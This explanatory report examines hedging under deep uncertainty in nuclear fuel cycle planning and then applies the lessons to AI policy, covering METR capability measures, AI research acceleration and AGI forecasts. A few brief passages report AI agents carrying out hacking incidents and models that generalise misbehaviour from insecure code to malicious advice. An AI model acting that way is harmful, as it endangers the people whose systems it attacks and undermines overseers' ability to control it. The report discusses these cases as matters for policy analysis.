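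Phathanapirom attributes the limit to the number of simulations, because m uncertain inputs with n values each produce nᵐ states. Three inputs with five values each would produce 125 states, so testing the 128 plans would take 16,000 simulations, which a fast simulator might manage. Six inputs would take two million. *Application of sensitivity analysis in DYMOND/Dakota to fuel cycle transition scenarios* varied four inputs together, including the date when reprocessing starts, its total capacity and the growth in demand. This kind of analysis shows which inputs matter most, so planners can reserve the full hedging calculation for those. Some check of this kind is necessary because, according to *Optimization under uncertainty for robust fuel cycle analyses*, small disturbances can upset the balance between the parts of an optimised plan.

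The model does not discount disposal costs, so it counts a $6,500 bill due in 55 years as $6,500. If money could earn 2% a year above inflation, setting aside about $2,200 now would cover that bill. Phathanapirom used a zero rate so that plans would not look good merely for postponing a liability. That is a defensible view of what one generation owes another, but it favours early reprocessing, because the planner pays for reprocessing decades before any burial bill would fall due. The model also charges interest on the construction of plants and reactors. Running it at one or two positive discount rates would show how much of the case for early plants depends on the zero rate.

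The planner can change course in 2050 and 2070, but the initial calculation does not fully account for this. According to the thesis, the planner compares complete building plans, each fixed until 2100, and starts on the one with the lowest regret. When new information arrives, the planner chooses again from the plans that share the same beginning. The recourse formula would instead assume that the planner responds to each outcome in the best way. An invented example shows that the two methods can lead to different choices.

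| Fixed plan | Regret if disposal is cheap | Regret if disposal is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Never build | 0 | 60 |
| Build only late | 25 | 18 |
| Build one early plant only | 20 | 22 |
| Build early and continue | 40 | 0 |

Among the fixed plans, the single early plant has the smallest maximum regret, 22, so a planner comparing only those plans would start building. But a planner who waits can build nothing if disposal is cheap and build late if it is expensive, which limits the maximum regret to 18. Starting early and then choosing whether to continue has a maximum regret of 20, so waiting is better once later choices are included. With other numbers, including them could make starting early better, so it is hard to tell which way the shortcut affected the thesis. Phathanapirom and colleagues avoided the problem in their later paper by using backward induction.

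The thesis assumes that a single body makes every decision over an 85-year horizon, something like the independent federal waste authority that the American Nuclear Society has proposed. But in the United States, electricity companies choose which reactors to build, while the federal government is responsible for the waste. A later paper by Phathanapirom and colleagues calls the single planner a "benevolent dictator" and replaces it with a government and an electricity company that want different things.

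## What changes when several parties decide, and what does the nuclear record show?

When a government and an electric utility share decisions about reactors and waste, a hedging strategy that suits one can leave the other worse off or with fewer options. Phathanapirom and colleagues devised a two-player game that is small enough to follow from beginning to end.

### A government, a utility and chance

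The game starts in 2018 with 100 gigawatts of light water reactors and has three moves.

1. The government spends its research budget on either waste disposal or reprocessing. Disposal research changes the odds of cheap disposal, while reprocessing research is certain to lower the price of reprocessing.
2. Chance sets the disposal cost. Burying a kilogram of spent fuel costs either $602 or $987.
3. In 2035 the utility, which knows both results, decides what to build. It can choose light water reactors, gas-cooled reactors that get more energy from their fuel, or fast reactors. Only fast reactors run on reprocessed fuel and so "close" the fuel cycle. The other two are types of thermal reactor.

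The players judge the outcome by the cost of electricity, the heat from the buried waste (which determines how large the repository must be) and how hard it would be to divert material for weapons. The government gives these equal weight, about 0.3 each. The utility puts 0.9 on cost, 0.1 on heat and nothing on diversion. The government's aims of reducing heat and making diversion harder conflict, because fast reactors reduce the heat in the repository but need plants that separate plutonium.

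The earlier recourse formula assumed that the same planner makes both choices. Here the second choice belongs to somebody else. Let g be the government's payoff and u the utility's. After the first step x and the state s, the utility chooses

y*(x, s) = the y with the largest u(x, y, s).

The government anticipates this response and chooses the x with the largest

Σ p(s | x) g(x, y*(x, s), s),

where p(s | x) is the probability of s after step x, since research can change the odds. Backward induction still solves the problem, but the government has to accept the response that is best for the utility.

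| Case | Disposal cost | Government's research | Utility builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the cost in advance | Low | None needed | Thermal reactors |
| Both know the cost in advance | High | Reprocessing | Fast reactors |
| Both hedge | Low or high | Disposal | Thermal reactors |
| Government is fixed on reprocessing research | High | Reprocessing | Fast reactors |

When the government and the utility both hedge, the fuel cycle never closes. The government funds disposal research because recycling looks unattractive given the odds it faces. Reprocessing then stays expensive, so the utility buries its fuel even if disposal turns out to be costly. If the government had funded recycling research instead, the utility would have built fast reactors at that same disposal cost, so the government's hedge removes the utility's option to recycle.

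Although Phathanapirom and colleagues describe their hedging strategy as maintaining flexibility, the utility following it builds thermal reactors regardless of what disposal costs, so new information about that cost never changes whether the fuel cycle closes.

Losing the option may still be worthwhile. In an invented example, the utility always buries its fuel if the government funds disposal research. If the government funds reprocessing research, the utility recycles its fuel when disposal is expensive.

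| Research funded | Government's cost, disposal cheap | Government's cost, disposal expensive | Utility's cost, disposal cheap | Utility's cost, disposal expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposal | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Reprocessing | 16 | 22 | 20 | 30 |

If disposal has a 40% chance of being expensive, the government's average cost is 18 with disposal research and 18.4 with reprocessing research, so it funds disposal research. That saves it 0.4 but costs the utility 4. Both would be better off if the government funded reprocessing research instead and the utility contributed 1. If the chance were only 5%, disposal research would save the government 5.3 and cost the utility 0.5, so no such deal would be possible. The government would also choose reprocessing research if it used minimax regret, because its largest regret is 6 with that research and 8 with disposal research. This would preserve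 the utility's option without any payment. Phathanapirom and colleagues instead had both players maximise their average payoff.

The players in the 2020 game cannot make deals, and backward induction can predict poor outcomes for players in that position. Phathanapirom's 2018 dissertation illustrates this with the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns and either can stop at any time. If both always continue, each ends up with 100. But whoever moves last gains 1 by stopping, so the other player should stop one turn earlier, and the same reasoning leads the first player to stop at once, leaving each with 1. A government and a utility can avoid this result by signing a contract, if each trusts the courts to enforce it.

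### How firm is the result?

The government's influence in the game depends on the small weight the utility gives to heat. According to Phathanapirom and colleagues, a utility that cared only about cost would build thermal reactors whatever research the government had funded. They make the utility care somewhat about heat because it may have to look after its own waste. Under a 1982 law, utilities paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards repositories the government was to develop. The government shut down its Yucca Mountain project in 2010, which left 39 states storing radioactive waste where it was produced. A government that wants companies to consider reprocessing could therefore change who pays for the waste, as well as what research it funds. Pierpoint had already examined how the industry might respond to a higher waste fee in her 2011 MIT dissertation.

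The price of fast reactors probably matters even more. In the 2020 game, they cost $4,155 per kilowatt, slightly less than the $4,177 for light water reactors. In the main case of the single-planner study, they cost $700 more than light water reactors. There, a planner who knew that burial would cost $1,000 a kilogram built no reprocessing plants. In the game, the utility can find it worthwhile to close the fuel cycle even though the "high" disposal cost is slightly below $1,000 a kilogram.

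The scoring method has the same menu problem as minimax regret. Phathanapirom and colleagues give the best path through the game a score of 1 on each measure, the worst path 0, and the others a proportionate score in between. Suppose costs range from 100 to 120. A path that costs 105 scores 0.75, which is 0.25 behind the cheapest. If somebody adds a path that costs 200, the same path scores 0.95, which is 0.05 behind. The utility still gives cost a weight of 0.9, but the difference between the two original paths now counts for a fifth as much. Adding a very expensive path could therefore make heat or weapons risks decide the choice. Fixing the scales before anyone lists the options would prevent this.

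Both players also know each other's aims and the true odds, so they face risk in Knight's sense. They value different things but agree about what is likely. The game leaves out the possibility that a government and an industry also disagree about the odds, in which case each could misjudge what the other would do next.

### The Transition Game

The 2018 dissertation contains a longer version, the Transition Game. The government has two units of research money to divide between disposal and reprocessing. Phathanapirom chose the odds below for demonstration.

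| Units for disposal research | Price of reprocessing 1 kg | Disposal at $144 per kg | $602 | $801 | $987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,964 | 0% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | $2,171 | 5% | 30% | 45% | 20% |
| 2 | $2,387 | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% |

The $144 figure applies if a new method, burial in deep boreholes, succeeds. Spending everything on disposal research cuts the average disposal cost from about $798 to $694 a kilogram. Spending everything on reprocessing research cuts the price of reprocessing by $423, about four times as much, but this helps only if someone reprocesses.

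The utility chooses its reactors in 2035, 2045 and 2055, and keeps to its last choice until 2100. It can build at most one reactor a year of any new type during the first ten years. By building them, it learns what later ones will cost. Before the 2045 choice, the government can offer a subsidy worth about $200 per kilowatt.

| Reactor | First units, per kW | Later units, per kW |
|---|---|---|
| Light water | $4,177 | $4,177 |
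| Gas-cooled | $5,135 | $3,000, $4,000 or $4,500 |
| Fast | $8,870 | $3,300, $4,155 or $5,900 |

Four possible disposal costs and three possible costs for each of the two new reactor types give 36 states of the world. With perfect information, the utility builds fast reactors in only three of them. In all three, fast reactors are at their lowest cost, gas-cooled reactors are above their lowest cost, and disposal is not cheap.

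When both players hedge, the government spends everything on disposal research and the utility starts building gas-cooled reactors, whatever the disposal cost. This gives the utility a real option. The first units cost $958 more per kilowatt than light water reactors, but there are few of them. If later units cost $3,000 per kilowatt, the utility saves $1,177 on every kilowatt it adds for the rest of the century, but if they cost $4,500, it returns to light water reactors. The utility never tries the same experiment with fast reactors, which would cost $4,693 more per kilowatt at the start.

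As a result, the utility never learns whether fast reactors would have become cheap. Suppose disposal and gas-cooled reactors both prove expensive, but fast reactors would have cost only $3,300. With perfect information, both players would favour closing the fuel cycle. The hedging utility instead tries gas-cooled reactors, abandons them and returns to light water reactors. In the single-planner study, the planner learned the key information on a fixed date whatever it did. Here the first step also determines what the players learn, so a hedge should be judged partly by the information it produces.

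The dissertation also suggests that the 2020 result is fragile. In the dissertation, the utility normally puts all its weight on cost, rather than the 0.9 behind the 2020 result. Fast reactors are then expected to make up only 1.3% of capacity, even if the government spends everything on reprocessing research. The subsidy doesn't change what the utility builds either, because the government subsidises whatever the utility was already going to build. The subsidy can make the utility switch to fast reactors only under some other sets of weights.

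Phathanapirom warns that the success of gas-cooled reactors may reflect optimistic costs. The estimates for later units came from a Chinese plant still under construction. The option to abandon limits the damage from such optimism, because the utility checks the estimate on a few reactors before committing. The option does not help with a cost that becomes visible only after ten years, such as early wear.

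### A few reactors first

Pierpoint's *A Decision Analysis Framework for the U.S. Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) compared staying with light water reactors, moving gradually to fast reactors, and moving to them rapidly. She scored each course on total cost and the mass of waste it left. For a planner who cares most about waste, she recommended building a few fast reactors early and many more later. This resembles the partial hedge in the single-planner study, with reactors in place of reprocessing plants.

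Phathanapirom objects that discounting drives the result. At an interest rate of 5%, a $4 billion reactor due in 50 years counts as only about $350 million today. A planner who wants less waste will then prefer to build most of the fast reactors late, even if waiting yields no new information. The single-planner study applied no discount to disposal costs, which favours early action. The two studies' discounting choices therefore favour opposite timings, and neither study shows how much of its recommended timing comes from the value of learning. Rerunning each model without the uncertainty would be a simple check. If the timing stayed the same, the plan would not really be a hedge. Phathanapirom also points out that Pierpoint assumed unlimited capacity in the supporting plants, which in practice could stand idle after the initial rush.

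Cardin and colleagues studied a different kind of staging, in which a planner adds reactors as demand grows. They modelled an imaginary province in a fast-growing country, with six possible sites and a 40-year horizon. They assumed demand grew by about 10% a year on average, and they discounted future costs at 10%. Public acceptance depended on a running score for recent nuclear accidents anywhere in the world. At a score of 5 the planner could no longer expand, and at 7 every plant had to close.

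The rigid plan called for building everything at the start. The flexible plans allowed building in phases and enlarging existing sites, extending the life of old plants, or all three. Cardin and colleagues tested the plans in 1,000 simulated futures that had not been used to design the plans.

| Plan | Average cost | Range covering 90% of futures | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | $143 billion | $104–194 billion | – |
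| Phasing and site expansion | $120 billion | $79–175 billion | $23 billion |
| Life extension only | $123 billion | $83–184 billion | $20 billion |
| All three | $108 billion | $67–171 billion | $35 billion |

The combined saving is less than the sum of the separate ones, because a planner who can easily add a reactor has less need to keep an old one. The savings are upper limits, since they leave out the cost of making the system flexible, such as the cost of a larger site. Flexibility was worth more at a lower discount rate, so discounting does not explain the savings.

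The comparison is nevertheless too favourable to flexibility. A plant in the model lasts 20 years unless the planner extends its life, and the rigid plan cannot replace plants that close. In one of the futures that Cardin and colleagues describe, the whole rigid fleet had shut by year 26. The province then had to buy its electricity at a penalty price of about twice the highest estimate of the cost of nuclear generation. Part of the $35 billion therefore comes from being able to build anything at all in the second half of the period. A fairer comparison would use a fixed schedule that included replacements.

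The rigid plan did better in a few futures. In one of them, accidents made nuclear power unpopular, so the planner could not expand when demand rose and had to close every plant after year 22. The rigid plan produced more electricity before then because it had built more at the start. A flexible plan depends on permission that other people may later refuse, perhaps because of an accident in another country. This is again a reason to do more at the start. Cardin and colleagues treat public opinion as random, but a real planner could try to earn later consent, or could lose it by building carelessly.

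### The American breeder programme

The United States faced a real version of this choice in the 1970s. A breeder is a fast reactor that makes more plutonium than it uses, so it needs very little fresh uranium. It would be valuable if the country built so many ordinary reactors that uranium became scarce. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, expected the country to have about 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but it had just under 100.

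Alan Manne and Richard Richels analysed the breeder reactor programme in 1978. According to Phathanapirom's summary, the uncertain factors in their study were uranium supply, growth in energy demand, environmental limits on coal and shale oil, and the availability of alternatives. They took the probabilities from questionnaires. They found that almost any programme to develop breeders had a positive expected benefit, even though the country might pay for the research and never use the reactors.

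The US government planned a demonstration breeder reactor on the Clinch River in Tennessee. In 1977 President Carter, who feared the spread of nuclear weapons, indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing and tried to cancel the project. Congress kept it alive, and President Reagan supported it and lifted Carter's restriction on reprocessing. Congress ended funding in 1983, before the reactor was built. By then its estimated cost had risen from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion.

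This outcome does not prove Manne and Richels wrong, just as a year without a fire does not prove that insurance was a waste. Suppose a programme costs 5 and saves 100 if uranium becomes scarce. It is worth funding if the chance of scarcity is above 5%. If the cost rises to 50, the chance must be above 50%. At Clinch River, the cost of keeping the option open rose while the need for it declined. Staging did help in one respect, because Congress could stop at one demonstration plant instead of a fleet.

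The tenfold error in the capacity forecast is more damaging to methods that rely on experts' probability estimates. If the experts surveyed share the official view of growth, averaging their answers repeats the mistake. Analysts using Robust Decision Making would have looked for the growth rate at which the breeder stopped being worthwhile. They could have done this without a correct forecast, but it would have helped only if they included futures in which growth nearly stops.

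Recent studies may not reflect this lesson. The 2020 game and the Transition Game both assume that demand for nuclear electricity grows by 2.3% a year, which makes the fleet more than six times as large by 2100. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, projected that rate only until 2040, and the dissertation calls it "aggressive". American nuclear capacity has stayed close to 100 gigawatts since about 1990. Without growth, the cost of an experiment would be spread over fewer new reactors, so the case for trying a new type would be weaker.

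Surveying the uranium supply was a cheaper hedge. Gilbert and Richels (1981) estimated the value of a federal survey that cost several million dollars. In their decision tree, as Phathanapirom describes it, the government could develop a breeder and a more efficient conventional reactor in parallel, develop only one, wait or stop. The later choices depended on the first, because a country that had built only a demonstration breeder could not go straight to a successor of the other type. Planners could learn something from the survey about the need for either reactor without committing to one.

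The breeder's history also shows a weakness in the two-player games, which assume that the government keeps the same weights for the rest of the century. Between 1977 and 1983, the White House reversed its position on reprocessing, and Congress first saved the demonstration plant and then cancelled it. A company deciding whether to build a reprocessing plant had to judge what future presidents would allow as well as what disposal would cost. No commercial plant opened after Reagan lifted the restriction. An option that depends on another party's policy is worth little to an investor who expects that policy to change before the plant has paid for itself.

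### Did governments use the studies?

The US Department of Energy has supported this research. Its fellowship programme paid for Phathanapirom's 2014 thesis, and the 2020 paper came partly from Oak Ridge, one of its national laboratories. But Phathanapirom presents the game in the dissertation as a proof of concept, and there is no good evidence that a government has chosen a fuel cycle policy based on a hedging study. The breeder analyses were the most closely tied to an actual decision, but the Clinch River project was cancelled despite their favourable results.

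Even an analysis that a government commissions for a particular decision may not settle it. In 1986 the Department of Energy scored five possible sites for a waste repository on several criteria, including deaths among workers and the public. It then recommended further study of the sites ranked first, third and fifth. Phathanapirom recounts that Gregory and Lichtenstein criticised the two reports in 1987 and noted that some decision analysts think such methods should inform policy without dictating it. That view is reasonable, but officials who depart from a ranking should explain which criterion or judgement they have changed, so that others can tell whether they corrected the analysis or ignored it.

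In 1987 Congress narrowed the search to Yucca Mountain, and in 2010 the government shut that project down. American power companies still do not reprocess their spent fuel. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to recommend a national policy on spent fuel and to evaluate reprocessing and recycling. The department therefore has to advise on much the same choice as the first one in the 2020 game, and the cost of disposal is still unknown.

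## What is unresolved about the course of AI?

A government writing rules for AI faces at least six open questions and doesn't know when any of them will be resolved. The planner in the single-planner nuclear study had one main unknown, the price of burial, and knew what year it would be resolved.

| Open question | Why it is hard to settle |
|---|---|
| How fast will capabilities grow? | The trend may change, and experts dispute how to measure it |
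| Does AI research speed itself up? | Different causal explanations fit the same data |
| How hard is it to keep systems within their instructions? | Tests on today's systems may not predict how stronger ones behave |
| How fast will use spread? | Past technologies offer conflicting precedents |
| Will AI help attackers or defenders more? | Both sides are still acquiring the capabilities that matter |
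| How will rivals respond? | They have not yet chosen, and the rule itself may affect their choice |

Disputes over the speed of growth are mostly about probabilities. On self-acceleration, control, the spread of use and the balance between attack and defence, experts disagree about cause and effect. The response of rivals is a strategic unknown, like the utility's choice in the two-player game, except that with AI nobody knows the other players' aims exactly. Agreement on all six questions would still not settle the dispute over values.

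Evidence on whether AI can be controlled is worrying but hard to extrapolate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* refers to several high-profile hacking incidents by autonomous AI agents in 2026. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) notes that a system that misbehaves in one way, such as writing insecure code, tends to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as giving malicious advice. One failure is therefore a warning about others, but regulators can't infer from it whether the next generation of systems will be easier or harder to control.

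Kolt and colleagues point out that an attack that works on one model may work on others of similar design. This helps attackers, but a developer who repairs a widely shared model protects all its users at once.

On the spread of use, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, set two precedents side by side. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, whereas American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into higher productivity across the sector. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

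It is unclear what AI developers that support a slowdown would do if a competitor kept going, because so far they have only made statements. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a slowdown in 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express.

### How fast are capabilities growing?

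The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the length of task that a model succeeds at on half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, which is usually several times longer than the model takes.

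METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. Contractors with about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each model attempts every task six times, and analysts fit a curve to its success rate. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

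where p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and k is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about five minutes. A long 50% horizon therefore does not mean that anyone can safely leave the model to work alone for that long.

METR's data fit exponential growth much better than a straight line, but the speed depends on which models the fit includes.

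| Data | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| Models since 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold | Nearly 300-fold |
| Updated tasks, November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10-fold | 100-fold |

The seven-month figure comes from Sarma and colleagues, and the 89-day figure comes from METR (2026), which published it with a larger set of tasks. In March, after that release, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements. The latest figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which took it from the news site The Information.

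METR has struggled to write tasks as fast as models learn to do them. Its January release raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Soon afterwards, METR (2026) described the enlarged set in a progress report as "now nearly saturated". In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model passes almost every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half, so its horizon becomes a guess that extrapolates beyond the tasks in the set.

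*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend describes work that a computer can check, and it is unclear how far the trend extends to work that needs judgement.

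Records of real use suggest that AI models succeed on much shorter tasks than benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, indicate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam analyses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some difference is expected because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave benchmark estimates three or four times as long as those from real use.

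If real and measured horizons grew at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would mean that real horizons lag by about five doublings, or 18 months at the latest pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. His evidence is a useful check on the benchmarks, but researchers may hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

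The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Naam reports that scores have risen steadily for years, and that a rise of about five points has accompanied a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. A steady climb on the index and exponential growth in task length can therefore describe the same progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains that neither can show the "true" rate of progress because AI capability has no scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. Without such a scale, one cannot say that progress is accelerating. Benchmarks can still rank models, and a regulator who cares about a particular ability can test for it directly.

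### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Better AI systems may speed up AI research, which would produce still better systems sooner. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose, hypothetically, that the first step of progress takes a year. If each step cuts the time needed for the next by 20%, ten steps take about four and a half years. But if each step also requires 25% more work than the last, the effects cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and ten steps take ten years.

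The most direct evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

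Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

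METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as the cause of the acceleration. It also warned that the index may overstate real gains and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two findings can be consistent, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

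Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR rightly treated this as very weak evidence. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, less than a year away. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Its findings make a real acceleration likely, but they cannot show that AI gains are compounding, because a one-time gain from better tools would look much the same after one year.

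### What are the forecasters predicting?

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They collected the following estimates, some of which use other definitions.

| Forecaster | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, late 2025 | AGI | About 2030, revised from about 2027 |
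| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria, which are easier to meet than many | About 2033 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2025 | AI's effect on society by 2040 | Comparable to a "technology of the century" |

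Some of these differences are about definitions. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, probably inside a company, from its wide use and from its measurable effects on society. A forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. The 69-year gap between the researchers' two answers partly reflects this distinction, since Sarma and colleagues take full automation to require deployment as well as capability. Wording can also move estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

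Differing definitions don't explain all of the disagreement among forecasts. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model counts systems as AGI only if they match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Yet Kokotajlo expects AGI sooner than Metaculus users do, even though they use a lower bar. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said at least 81% and another quarter said 30% or less, although the question leaves little room for confusion about its meaning.

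Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to three questions of fact. The first is whether developers can reach AGI by scaling up present systems or need new methods. Training runs costing $10 billion or more should provide evidence on this, particularly if the resulting models are tested on unfamiliar kinds of problems. The second is how fast systems would improve once they match people. The best evidence on this is companies' internal research data. The third is how fast AGI would change the economy. Evidence from today's systems may not settle this question, because the slow effects so far are consistent with both a technology that spreads slowly and one whose benefits arrive after a long delay.

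The forecasts are not independent either. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. An error in that measure could affect several forecasts, much as the breeder studies risked repeating the official view of nuclear growth.

### Deep uncertainty or an ordinary forecasting problem?

One can reasonably argue that the course of AI is hard to forecast but not deeply uncertain. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and models' training error falls predictably as they get larger. Abilities may seem to appear suddenly only because they are scored pass-or-fail, since finer scoring often shows smooth improvement. Metaculus users have a good record on short, well-specified questions. A Bayesian would add that officials can put odds on different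 growth rates and update those odds with each new model.

This case is strongest over short periods. In three months, METR's horizon grows about 1.3-fold with a seven-month doubling time and twofold with an 89-day one, so a planner could use a range. After two years, the two projections differ by a factor of about 27. Experts can also be proved wrong within a short period. Kolt and colleagues recall that the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems in one benchmark to resist AI for several years, but OpenAI's o3 model soon solved over 25% of them, up from 2% for earlier models. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

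The case for deep uncertainty would hold without such misses, which happen in every field. Weather forecasters learn how far to trust their forecasts by checking thousands of them against what happened, but nobody has such a record for predicting AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 past predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts. Forecasts can also change the outcome by attracting investment or prompting regulation.

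More data alone may not produce agreement. METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, even though they could see it unredacted. A better capability forecast would not show whether a government could control the resulting systems or how its rivals would react. Growth over the next few months looks like an ordinary forecasting problem, but the effects of a rule over several years meet the definition of deep uncertainty, because experts disagree about both how the rule would lead to those effects and how likely they are.

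### How does AI differ from the fuel cycle?

AI has no counterpart to the repository's opening date, and there may never be a clear moment when the uncertainty about it is resolved. A repository's price eventually becomes known, but a dangerous AI capability may first exist inside a company, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that controlled tests can always establish that it exists.

The time available is also much shorter. The nuclear planner chose every ten years, and the Thames plan allows decades for a barrier. With exponential growth, the trigger formula for the barrier becomes

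T = K / 2^((L + d)/D),

where K is the level of capability by which the stricter rule must be in force, L + d is the time needed to decide and act, and D is the doubling time, leaving aside measurement error. Suppose, as an invented example, that K is a horizon of 1,000 hours and the government needs a year. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, it would reach its trigger in about 20 months if the doubling time were seven months, in five months if it were 3.6 months, and in seven weeks if it were 89 days. The nuclear planner could wait for a better estimate of the trend, but an AI regulator might use up the whole interval doing so.

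The regulated companies also control part of the evidence. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration included unreleased models, and without the newest of these it was about 1.7 instead of 1.9. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave commercial sensitivity as one reason and said that publishing the details could show others how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but the redaction leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

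Giving outside reviewers access can change the assessment of whether a warning threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but concluded that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anyone can measure the height of the tide in the Thames, but the equivalent measurements for AI are mostly held inside the companies, and METR saw Anthropic's because the company invited it in.

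## What have studies of AI policy under deep uncertainty found?

Writers on AI policy often recommend these methods but rarely use them. Only one published study appears to have applied Robust Decision Making to an AI policy question with a quantitative model, and it concerns automation and inequality, not dangerous capabilities. Most other work is crisis exercises, strategy papers that discuss scenarios without simulating them, and proposals for models that nobody has built.

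### Automation, growth and inequality

Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, asked how policymakers can keep the economy growing while limiting wealth inequality as AI improves. The question is urgent because competition between the United States and China may spread AI through the economy before governments have a coherent policy. Sytsma used robust decision-making (RDM) to analyse thousands of possible futures. RAND (2025) described the aim as understanding the trade-offs between automation policies.

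Such an analysis can inform the debate over whether to encourage or slow automation. In an invented example, a government wants growth of at least 2.5% a year and wants the richest tenth of households to receive at most 52% of income.

| Policy | Growth if AI mostly helps workers | Richest tenth's share | Growth if AI mostly replaces workers | Richest tenth's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage automation | 3.0% | 46% | 4.0% | 60% |
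| Slow automation | 2.0% | 45% | 2.5% | 50% |
| Encourage it, but slow it if wages fall behind | 3.0% | 46% | 3.2% | 52% |

Encouraging automation fails the inequality standard if AI replaces workers, and slowing it fails the growth standard if AI helps them. An analyst who sees both failures can design the third policy, which meets both standards in both futures. The analyst then looks for futures in which the third policy also fails, such as one where wages fall behind only after firms have replaced most of their staff.

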